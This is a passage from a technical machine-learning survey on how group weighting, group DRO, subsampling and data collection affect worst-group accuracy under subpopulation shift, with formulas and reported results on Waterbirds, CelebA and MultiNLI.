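
A more encouraging case resembles an idealised Waterbirds. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, assume two classes and two attribute values, with the same covariance in all four groups. The difference between the class means is the same for both attribute values, and it is perpendicular to the difference between the attribute means after the features are rescaled by their covariance. If the groups are also normally distributed, rescaling turns them into four identical round clouds at the corners of a rectangle. Reflecting the rectangle swaps its corners, so giving each group the same total weight is optimal. The boundary then runs midway between the classes and ignores the attribute.

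Stromberg and colleagues prove that, when data are unlimited, removing examples until the groups are equal in size gives the same model as reweighting the groups to equal totals. Under squared loss and their symmetry assumptions, this model's worst-group accuracy is at least as high as that of standard training. Their theorem compares balancing only with standard training, while the symmetry argument also covers every other weighting.

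They also show that unlimited data don't compensate for wrong attribute labels. Suppose each minority group makes up 2% of the data and 10% of the attribute labels are wrong. By their formula, balancing according to those labels gives each minority group only about 7% of the weight, instead of 25%.

Equal totals also minimise the average loss on a test population where the groups are equally common. Holstege and colleagues show that, in their linear regression model, the best group shares for average test loss approach the test population's shares as the sample grows. Their two groups differ only in the intercept and have equal noise, like groups A and B without the extra 0.2, so equal totals minimise the worst-group loss as well. If one group had more noise, different weights would minimise the worst-group loss, but the best weights for the average loss would still match the test shares.

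### When one model is best for every group

Balance does not matter if a single model minimises every group's loss at once. That model also minimises any weighted sum of the losses. If every weight is positive, any other minimiser of the sum must also be best for each group, because no other group's loss could fall below its minimum to offset a higher one. This holds whether or not the losses are convex.

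For example, let A have loss $t^2$ and B have loss $t^2+0.2$. Every weighting gives $t=0$. The multipliers from the min-max problem put all the weight on B, because its loss is higher, but any other weights work too. A group whose loss is below the maximum can have positive weight without raising the worst-group loss if the same model minimises its loss.

Each group may still need some positive weight. If Waterbirds contained only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, a rule based on the background would fit as well as one based on the bird. With unlimited data and images that always show which type of bird is present, any positive weight on the other two groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, makes the bird rule fit better.

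A closely related case is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that weighting is unnecessary if the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and labels. If it does not, unweighted training finds the best approximation for the training inputs, which can be very different from the best one for the test inputs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for parametric models that contain the true relationship, unweighted maximum likelihood is optimal among all estimators.

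These results apply to groups such as those in Waterbirds only if the input determines the label, which is a strong condition. The label is part of each group's definition, so the groups would otherwise disagree on the label for some inputs. A frozen network's features may not determine the label, and even if they do, a linear last layer may be unable to use them fully.

The group weights evidently matter on CelebA, where balancing greatly improved last-layer retraining. With enough data, balancing would have helped little if one classifier had been best for every group.

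### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO finds the group weights and the model together. Each step of the algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues uses a sample from one group. It first raises that group's weight according to the sample's loss and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then adjusts the model by a gradient step on the same sample, multiplied by the group's new weight. If one updates all the groups at once, the rule for the weights $q_g$ is

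$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h(\theta)}},$$

where the step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move.

The rule follows from the min-max problem. When the model is fully trained for the current weights, the slope of the outer objective with respect to a group's weight is that group's loss. Raising the weights of high-loss groups therefore moves the weights in a direction that increases the outer objective.

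With equal starting weights, $\eta=1$ and full retraining after each step, B's weight in the worked example rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.57 and 0.59, then settles at 0.60. With a constant of 1.2, A's weight shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Large steps or noisy losses can make the weights oscillate.

An earlier version of group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They prove that, with their gradual rule and a convex loss, the worst-group loss of the model averaged over $T$ steps approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

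Group DRO needs a model that can't fit every training sample. With default settings on CelebA, standard training and group DRO both fitted nearly all the training samples, and each had 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. With a much stronger penalty on the parameters, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for standard training and 86.7% for group DRO.

#### The adjustment for group size

Even with the strong penalty, test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term for the expected gap to each group's training loss:

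$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of samples and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C=2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

In the two-group example, adding 0.2 to B's loss would raise its best weight from 0.6 to 0.7. This adjustment moves weight towards small groups, although the variance they cause can be a reason to move weight away from them. The added term vanishes when data are unlimited.

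On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a constant overcorrects. At $C=4$ on Waterbirds, performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

#### Comparison with fixed weights

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with fixed balanced weights, which they implemented by sampling each group equally often. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent, with standard errors in brackets:

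| Dataset | Standard training | Fixed balanced weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

Group DRO's leads on Waterbirds and CelebA are at most about twice their standard errors, and it had an extra setting to tune, the size adjustment. Idrissi and colleagues later found no clear difference on these two datasets. The 13-point lead on MultiNLI is much stronger evidence. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that some groups are easier to fit than others and that balancing overemphasised the rare group. That would fit the theory, in which groups of unequal difficulty need unequal weights. But better fixed weights might have matched group DRO's result.

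### When no fixed weights reproduce the solution

For a full neural network, the loss is not convex in the parameters, and suitable fixed weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the best model has a worst loss of 0.6. Whatever the weights, one of two other models minimizes the weighted loss, and both have a worst loss of 1.0.

Słowik and Bottou give a similar example with an explicit formula. The two group losses are $\tanh(1+t)$ and $\tanh(1-t)$, each plus a tiny multiple of $t^2$. The worse loss is lowest at $t=0$, where both losses equal 0.76. The slopes there are equal and opposite, so only equal weights make them cancel. But the equally weighted average has a peak at $t=0$, so training moves away from it. At $t=2$ the average has fallen to about 0.12, while the worse loss has risen to nearly 1.

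They prove that the slopes can always cancel in this way when the losses are differentiable. At any local minimum of the worst-group loss, some weights make the weighted gradient zero. Otherwise a small step could lower every group's loss at once, so the point would not be a minimum. The gap between group DRO and fixed weights exists because a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum.

This gap may matter little in practice. Słowik and Bottou point out that the usual step-by-step algorithms also move the model downhill on a weighted loss, so they can't settle at such points either. They see no substantial practical difference between running these algorithms and training on a well-chosen fixed mixture. They also conjecture that the problem is rare in large networks, because the loss surfaces of these networks are nearly flat in most directions. For last-layer retraining with a convex loss,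 the gap disappears, and some fixed totals can match the best worst-group loss group DRO could reach.

Finding those totals still requires solving the min-max problem, which Thudi and Maddison do for models flexible enough to represent any bounded function. Fixed optimal weights exist here too, because the loss is convex in the model's predictions even when it isn't convex in the parameters. Under cross-entropy, these weights maximize the uncertainty about the label given the input, averaged over the mixture. Thudi and Maddison's method, MixMax, fits one model per group, combines the models' predictions to estimate the loss of any mixture, and adjusts the weights with a multiplicative rule like group DRO's.

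The MixMax experiments used gradient-boosted decision trees on US census data and on CelebA's attribute annotations, without the photographs. When label frequencies differed moderately between groups, the MixMax weights improved test accuracy by a relative 2.3% to 5.9% over balanced data. The trees only approximate the theorem's unrestricted models, but the results support its prediction that fixed unequal weights can beat equal ones.

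## How small groups move the best weights away from equality

With unlimited data, a group's size does not affect its best weight. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and a balanced weighting gives them a quarter of the total weight.

Suppose half of all waterbirds face left. In a random sample of 56, the share facing left typically differs from 50% by about 7 percentage points, compared with less than one point in a sample of 3,498. If too many of the 56 face left, a model can lower its weighted loss by treating facing left as a sign of a waterbird. Under standard training, the 56 images have 1.2% of the weight, so this chance imbalance hardly changes the model. Under balanced weights, it can change the model a lot, and another sample of 56 would change it differently.

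Giving a small group more weight therefore corrects for its small influence on the model, but makes the model depend more on which examples happened to be sampled from that group. The best weight balances these two effects.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much a weighting relies on a few samples. If $n$ independent values have the same variance $v$, their weighted average has variance $v\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ sum to one. A plain average of $m$ values has variance $v/m$. The two are equal when

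$$m=n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_g W_g^2/n_g}.$$

The last form applies when all $n_g$ samples in a group share its total $W_g$ equally. Standard training gives $n_{\text{eff}}=n$, the highest possible value.

For balanced Waterbirds weights,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498}+\frac{1}{1057}+\frac{1}{184}+\frac{1}{56}}\approx 652.$$

So 4,795 images provide about as much information as 652 equally weighted ones. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 73% of the sum in the denominator. Even with unlimited images in the other three groups, the effective sample size could not exceed 16 × 56 = 896. Removing images to balance the groups leaves 224 with equal weights, so the effective sample size is 224.

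Moving the weights moderately away from equality recovers much of the loss. If waterbirds on land get 15% of the weight and the other three groups share the rest equally, the effective sample size rises from 652 to 1,067.

A weighting can have a high effective sample size and still be bad. Standard training has the highest effective sample size but often the worst accuracy on small groups, because it gives a precise estimate of the wrong model.

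### A regression with two groups

Holstege and colleagues work out the trade-off for a linear regression. Each sample has $d$ normally distributed features $x$ and an outcome

$$y=a_g+\beta\cdot x+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The two groups have the same slopes $\beta$ but different intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$. The fitted model has only one intercept, so it can't suit both groups.

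Group 1 makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test data. Training gives it a total weight of $p$. In a large sample the fitted intercept is close to $p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0$, which misses group 1's intercept by $(1-p)(a_1-a_0)$ and group 0's by $p\,(a_1-a_0)$. Averaging the squared errors over the test population gives the bias term,

$$B^2=\bigl[p_{\text{te}}(1-p)^2+(1-p_{\text{te}})p^2\bigr](a_1-a_0)^2.$$

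The variance term is the extra loss that comes from estimating $d+1$ coefficients from noisy data:

$$V=\frac{(d+1)\,\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad \frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}=\frac{p^2}{n_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{n_0}.$$

Here $n_1=n\,p_{\text{tr}}$ and $n_0=n-n_1$ are the numbers of training samples in the two groups. The expected test loss is approximately $B^2+V+\sigma^2$.

The bias is smallest at $p=p_{\text{te}}$ and the variance at $p=p_{\text{tr}}$. Both grow with the squared distance from those points. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

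$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(a_1-a_0)^2}.$$

The best weight is thus an average of the test share and the training share, with the training share weighted $\eta$ times as heavily. More noise, more features or a smaller minority group raises $\eta$ and moves the best weight towards standard training. More data or a larger gap between the intercepts moves it towards the test share. If there is no gap, one model suits both groups and standard training is best.

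Take a test population with equal groups ($p_{\text{te}}=0.5$), a minority group with 5% of the training data, 50 features, and a noise variance and intercept gap of one. Then $\eta$ is about $1{,}074/n$. The losses below leave out the noise $\sigma^2$, which no weighting can reduce:

| Training samples | Minority samples | Best minority weight $p^*$ | Loss, standard training | Loss, equal weights | Loss, best weights |
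|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.555 | 0.787 | 0.490 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.42 | 0.463 | 0.304 | 0.296 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 0.49 | 0.454 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

With 500 samples, equal weights do worse than no reweighting. This happens whenever $\eta$ is above one, which here means fewer than about 1,074 samples. The figures for 500 samples are rough because the formulas are approximations for large samples and the minority group has only 25 samples for a model with 51 coefficients.

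With 5,000 samples, the best weight is visibly below one half, but using it instead of equal weights lowers the loss by less than 3%. The loss changes slowly near its minimum, so equal weights can do almost as well even when the best weights are clearly unequal.

### The worst group in the same model

The formula for $p^*$ minimises the average loss over a test population with equal groups, not the loss of the worst group. The same approximations also give the best weight for the worst group.

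Both groups have the same variance term because their features have the same distribution. Group 1's loss is therefore $(1-p)^2(a_1-a_0)^2+V+\sigma^2$, and group 0's has $p^2$ in place of $(1-p)^2$. If group 1 has less than half of the weight, it is the worst group. Raising $p$ lowers its bias but raises the variance for both groups. For a minority group, the best weight is

$$p^*_{\text{worst}}=\min\left\{\frac12,\;\frac{1+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}\right\}.$$

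In the example, the best weight for the worst-group loss is 0.35 with 500 samples. It reaches exactly 0.5 at just under 1,000 samples and stays there, whereas the best weight for the average loss only approaches 0.5. With 500 samples, the average loss is lowest at a weight of 0.19, which gives a worst-group loss of 0.797, slightly higher than the 0.787 from equal weights.

So even when only the worst group matters, a small sample can justify giving a minority group less than half of the weight. In this model, though, the sample has to be much smaller than it would if the goal were to minimize the average loss.

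### When a small class needs more than an equal share

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for classification in *Thumb on the Scale*. They study last-layer retraining with two classes of unequal size and look for the weight that minimises the worse class's error rate. Their groups are the classes, with no spurious attribute.

In their model, the features of each class form a round normal cloud, and a linear classifier minimises squared loss. The number of features $d$ and of samples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\delta=d/n$. The minority class has a share $\pi_+$ of the data and the majority class $\pi_-$. Multiplying the minority's losses by $\pi_-/\pi_+$ would equalise the class totals, but the two classes have equal error rates at a higher factor,

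$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

Stromberg and colleagues prove that this factor minimises the worse of the two classes' errors if raising a class's weight always lowers that class's error and raises the other's. This condition held in their simulations. The second term disappears when there are many samples per feature.

The minority class needs the extra weight because of overfitting. A heavily weighted sample pulls the model towards itself, so its training loss is lower than the loss on new samples of its class. This gap is larger for the minority class because its samples have larger weights. Training therefore understates the minority's loss and places the boundary too close to that class, and a higher weight moves the boundary away from it.

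One of their examples has a minority share of 20%, one feature for every five samples, and class means four standard deviations apart. Solving their equations for several factors gives these error rates, in percent:

| Factor on minority loss | Minority's share of weight | Minority error | Majority error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.36 | 1.67 | 5.52 |
| 3 | 43% | 5.92 | 3.50 | 4.71 |
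| 4 | 50% | 5.65 | 4.09 | 4.87 |
| 7 | 64% | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.51 |

The best factor for the worse class is 7, which gives the minority 64% of the weight. But of these four, the factor of 3 has the lowest average error, and it gives the minority less than half the weight. The conflict with Holstege and colleagues is therefore largely about which error to minimize. In the same model, limited data can move the best minority weight below equality for average error and above it for the worst class.

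Stromberg and colleagues say the factor of 7 strongly outperforms the factor of 4, but by their equations it lowers the worst class's error by only 0.14 percentage points and raises the majority's error by 1.4 points. Keeping all the samples matters more than choosing between these factors. Removing majority samples until the classes are equal in size gives both classes an error of 9.1%, because fewer samples are left for the same number of features.

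If $\delta$ is above $2\pi_+$, the minority class has the higher error at every finite weight, and the theory implies that its weight should be raised without limit.

They tested the formula by retraining the last layer of an image network on small random subsets of held-out data. For CelebA, the task was to recognise straight hair, which appears in 21% of the photographs. The network has hundreds of features, but three directions captured 99% of their variance, so they set $d=3$. With 20 samples, the formula raised the factor from 3.8 to 5.3, and the higher factor gave much better accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 samples, the correction almost vanished, and the best factor in the experiment differed from the formula's. On a task with planes and trucks, where 9% of the images show planes, the formula predicted the best factor quite well, though with 20 samples the minority class had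 only one or two images.

### Equal and unequal totals on the same features

Holstege and colleagues tested most directly whether giving each group equal total weight is best in practice. They refitted the last layer of a trained network twice, once with a method's standard weights and once with weights they had optimised. Both fits used the same features and data, unlike the full-network comparisons in which group DRO did well on MultiNLI.

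The optimisation starts with the same total weight for each group. After fitting the last layer, it calculates how a small change in each group's weight would affect the loss on held-out data, adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and refits the layer. It repeats this 100 or 200 times and keeps the weights with the lowest held-out loss. All samples in a group share one weight, though similar methods can set a separate weight for each sample.

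They applied this to five methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI with 50,000 training pairs, and ran each comparison five times. Three of the methods normally balance the groups: multiplying the loss, removing samples, and deep feature reweighting. The optimised weights minimise the average loss over equally common groups for these three methods, and the worst-group loss for group DRO and Just Train Twice.

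Optimised weights gave a significant gain on the measure each method targets in 12 of 15 cases at the 10% level, and in eight at the 5% level. The largest gain was 5.61 points, for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. The same method lost 3.7 points on CelebA, where the optimisation had failed to improve worst-group accuracy even on the held-out data. Just Train Twice normally picks one weighting factor from a short list and applies it to all misclassified samples, and on CelebA this simple search found better weights than the optimisation did.

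Since this count mixes two measures, worst-group accuracy alone is more useful here. These are the figures in percent, with standard weights first and optimised weights second:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by multiplying the loss | 82.6 → 85.4 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| Balanced by removal | 81.9 → 85.5 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 82.3 → 84.0 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 78.2 → 79.7 |
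| Group DRO | 84.3 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 89.7 | 75.7 → 76.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3 → 84.9 | 79.2 → 75.6 | 72.4 → 76.2 |

Only the first three rows compare equal totals with optimised ones. In seven of those nine comparisons, worst-group accuracy rose significantly, by 1.1 to 4.0 points, although the weights were optimised for average loss. In the other two, both on CelebA, it stayed level with deep feature reweighting and fell 4.3 points with removal, far more than the variation between runs. Weights that are best for the average can therefore harm the worst group in practice too.

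The first row is the cleanest evidence that balance isn't necessary. When a method balances groups by removing samples, changing the group shares also changes how many samples it keeps, so some of the gain could come from the additional data. The method in the first row multiplies the loss instead, so it uses every sample under both weightings. Both weightings also used the same penalty on the coefficients, which Holstege and colleagues had tuned for the standard weights, so the comparison may even favour balance. Worst-group accuracy still rose on all three datasets.

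The test is less one-sided than that suggests, because the optimised weights make more use of the group labels in the held-out data. With standard weights, those labels only help to choose the penalty. Holstege and colleagues also gave the Waterbirds validation data the same skewed group shares as the training data, so its 1,199 images would include only about 14 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the usual validation set. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the 82.3% for deep feature reweighting in this test and the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported.

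#### Does the gain come from small samples?

If equal totals do worse because of variance, the gain should shrink as the effective sample size grows. For balanced weights, the effective sample size is about 650 on Waterbirds, 8,400 on the reduced MultiNLI and 20,200 on CelebA. When the method multiplies the loss by the weights, average accuracy over the groups rises by 1.13, 0.35 and 0.23 points respectively, in the predicted order.

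Holstege and colleagues also tested this within CelebA by discarding parts of the data. The gain was largest when they kept about 10%, which left roughly 140 blond men in the training set. It was smaller at 5%, probably because the held-out set was then too small for choosing good weights.

The gains in worst-group accuracy don't follow the same order. The largest is 4.0 points on MultiNLI, compared with 2.9 on Waterbirds. Variance may not be the only cause, because groups that differ in difficulty can need unequal totals even with unlimited data. These experiments show that unequal totals can do better, but they don't separate the effect of variance from that of difficulty.

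Optimised weights also made accuracy on Waterbirds less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. This fits the variance explanation, since a stronger penalty is another way to stop a model from fitting noise in a few samples.

### Collecting data instead of weighting it

For someone who can still collect data, collecting equal numbers from each group is better than raising the weight of a small group. A new Waterbirds training set of 4,795 images, with about 1,199 in each group, would give the groups equal total weight, as reweighting does, but its effective sample size would be 4,795 instead of 652.

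*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge et al., 2021) studies how to divide a fixed number of samples between groups. Suppose we want to estimate a given model's weighted loss, where group $g$ has total weight $W_g$ and $n_g$ samples. If the losses within each group have standard deviation $s_g$, the estimate has variance $\sum_g W_g^2 s_g^2/n_g$. This is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $W_g s_g$, which makes each sample's weight, $W_g/n_g$, proportional to $1/s_g$. If all groups are equally noisy, every sample should have the same weight, and group sizes should be proportional to $W_g$. For the same total weight, a noisier group should have more samples, each with a lower weight.

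Their model of how a group's error falls with more data is

$$\text{error}_g\approx\frac{c_g}{n_g^{\,r}}+\frac{b_g}{n^{\,q}}+e_g.$$

The first term depends on the group's own samples, the second depends on all samples, and $e_g$ is the error that remains no matter how much data one collects.

Suppose only the first term matters and $r=1$, so the error of group $g$ is $c_g/n_g$. The largest error is smallest when group sizes are proportional to $c_g$. All groups then have the same error, and moving samples from one group to another would raise the first group's error. Equal group sizes are best only if the constants $c_g$ are equal.

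For example, let $c$ be 10 for group A and 30 for group B, with 1,000 samples to collect:

| Division | Samples from A | Samples from B | Error of A | Error of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 500 | 500 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Lowest average error | 366 | 634 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Lowest worst error | 250 | 750 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

If errors fall more slowly as samples are added, the best division is more unequal. With an exponent $r$, the sizes that minimise the worst error are proportional to $c_g^{1/r}$. Rolf and colleagues estimated exponents close to 0.5 on a set of small images of animals and vehicles. With an exponent of 0.5, group B would need nine times as many samples as A instead of three times.

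Extra data from minorities is often worth collecting even when the only goal is low average error over the real population. For that goal, a group's best share of the training data is proportional to $(\gamma_g c_g)^{1/(r+1)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population. With equal constants $c_g$ and $r=1$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the training data.

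Rolf and colleagues also varied the group shares on five datasets while keeping the training set size fixed. Population loss hardly changed over the middle range of shares, although the losses of individual groups changed considerably. Reweighting helped most when one group was very scarce. It helped less than choosing better shares would have, and its advantage shrank when the shares were well chosen. On one dataset, where the task was to predict star ratings from book reviews, reweighting increased the loss.

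They used the book reviews to test whether a small pilot sample is enough to find the best division. From 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, they estimated how each genre's error falls with more data, and chose the division with the lowest predicted worst error. On average over ten trials, training on this division gave a lower worst-group loss than training on an equal one at all four sizes of new training set, without raising the population loss. But the recommendations were unstable for larger sets. For 40,000 new reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

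Group sizes don't always matter this much. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that how training data is divided among subgroups is crucial for some and irrelevant for others, and that a group that is scarce or does badly won't necessarily benefit from more data. It proposes predicting whether the division matters from how separable the subgroups are in a model's internal features. In the error model of Rolf and colleagues, the division is irrelevant when $c_g$ is zero for every group, because a sample from any group then helps all of them equally.

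## When sample weights stop changing the model

Sample weights matter when a model can't fit all its training data. Lowering the loss on one image then raises it on another, and the weights determine which errors remain. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to data from a curve. The model must make errors somewhere, so changing the weights usually changes the fit.

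A large network can often fit every training image, so it doesn't have to fit some worse to fit others better. If the loss is zero on every sample, the weighted loss is also zero, whatever the sample weights are. Many models fit the training data this well, and they can differ widely on new images. Training reaches one of these models depending on the algorithm and the starting point, and sometimes the sample weights don't affect which one.

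### Why the weights drop out

A linear classifier gives a sample $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ the score $\theta\cdot x$. The sample's margin is $m=y\,(\theta\cdot x)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The data are separable if some $\theta$ gives every sample a positive margin. Doubling that $\theta$ doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so the logistic loss has no minimum. Without a penalty, the parameters grow without bound during training, and only their direction, which determines the decision boundary, converges.

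For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight $w$ therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin. With balanced Waterbirds weights, a waterbird on land has 62.5 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to a shift of $\ln 62.5\approx 4.1$. This shift is large relative to margins of around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

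Suppose there is one sample of each class, a majority sample at 0 and a minority sample at 1, and the minority sample has 62.5 times the weight. The score is $s(x-c)$, with slope $s$ and threshold $c$. For a given slope, the threshold with the lowest weighted loss is $c=\tfrac12-\ln(62.5)/(2s)$:

| Slope | Threshold, equal weights | Threshold, minority weighted 62.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
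| 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For any fixed positive weights, the threshold returns to the midpoint as the slope grows. But the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. Halving the remaining shift requires doubling the slope, which means roughly squaring the number of steps.

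The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training sample. In any number of dimensions, unweighted gradient descent on separable data tends to this boundary. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for why whole-number weights don't change this boundary. Giving a sample a weight of 62 is the same as including it 62 times, and the extra copies don't change any distances.

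A weight of zero is different, because it removes the sample. If that sample was one of those nearest the boundary, the boundary moves.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that the classifier's direction approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, for any positive weights within fixed bounds. The weights affect only the constant multiplying this rate. Convergence is faster when the samples nearest the boundary have the largest weights. When the data are not separable, the paper splits them into a separable part and the rest, and the weights still determine the solution on the rest.

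### What happens in real networks

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect on that share.

Networks trained with different sample weights also made similar predictions on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine runs per weighting, which removes some of the randomness.

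Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference to this result. The flipped labels make the classes overlap in principle, but the network could still fit every training label. In a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. People normally fine-tune that model for three or four passes, so the weights would still have an effect.

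Removing images from one class did change the predictions, and multiplying the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

### Weights that change during training

Group DRO and similar methods keep adjusting their weights, so a result about fixed weights doesn't cover them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the result to any method that trains on a weighted average of the sample losses, even if the weights change at every step.

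The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, so there must be at least as many features as samples. Whatever the weights, each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one such combination fits every label, so all weightings that reach zero training loss produce the same model. Training is guaranteed to reach zero loss if the learning rate is small enough and each sample's weight converges to a positive value.

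Zhai and colleagues tested this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, balanced weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Group DRO's weights settled because their updates depend on the losses, which shrank to zero. The total weight it gives each group can therefore change a lot during training without affecting the final model.

They prove similar results in three other cases, with different assumptions:

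| Model | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide, fully connected network | squared | Predictions approach those of standard training as the width grows |
| Linear | logistic | Same maximum-margin direction, if the inputs are linearly independent |
| Very wide network with a squared penalty | squared or logistic | Weights matter little unless the penalty visibly worsens the fit to the training data |

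No result covers wide networks trained with logistic loss and no penalty, because the proofs approximate the network by a linear model, and that approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that very wide networks may not behave like ordinary ones, and that the theory assumes very long training.

They conclude that reweighting methods do not improve on standard training, but the theorems support this only for models trained until they fit nearly every sample. The strongly penalised group DRO models that reached 86.7% on CelebA's worst group did not fit the training data that closely.

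### Model size, and removal against reweighting

If a model's capacity determines whether sample weights matter, making a reweighted model larger should eventually make it worse on small groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CelebA, where they trained a small image network at widths from 1 to 96, weighting the loss to balance the groups. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

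On Waterbirds, the model was an unpenalised logistic regression on random combinations of features from a frozen pretrained network, again trained with balanced weights. With 90 combinations, the worst-group error was 26.6%. With enough combinations to fit every training image, the error was never below 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of samples a model must memorise, meaning fit through their individual noise instead of a general pattern. Among models that fit every sample, training favours the one with the smallest parameters, and memorising samples makes the parameters larger. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 minority images, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise the images where the bird is hard to recognise. If those make up more than 5% of the 4,795 images, relying on the background requires less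 memorisation, so training favours it.

Weighting the loss doesn't change how many images a model must memorise if it relies on the background or on the bird, but removing images does. Balancing by removal leaves 224 images, and the background suggests the wrong label in 112 of them. A model that relies on the background must memorise those 112, so relying on the bird now takes less memorisation unless the bird is hard to recognise in more than half of the 224. This comparison is rough because it assumes every image is equally hard to memorise.

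The experiments support this account. When the groups were balanced by removing examples, larger networks did better on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively.

The gap between 15.1% and 25.6% reflects network size as well as removal, because the first figure comes from a large network and the second from the smallest one. Among networks large enough to fit every image, the figures to compare are 15.1% and more than 60%.

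Two training sets with equal group totals can therefore produce very different models. Removing images from Waterbirds and multiplying the loss can both give each group 25% of the weight. In a linear classifier that fits every sample, multiplying the loss leads to the maximum-margin boundary of all 4,795 images, as standard training does, while removal leads to the maximum-margin boundary of the 224 images that remain. In this regime, the result depends on which samples are present.

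### Why discarding data can move the boundary the right way

Removing samples changes a maximum-margin boundary. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) trace the benefit of this change to the most extreme samples in each group.

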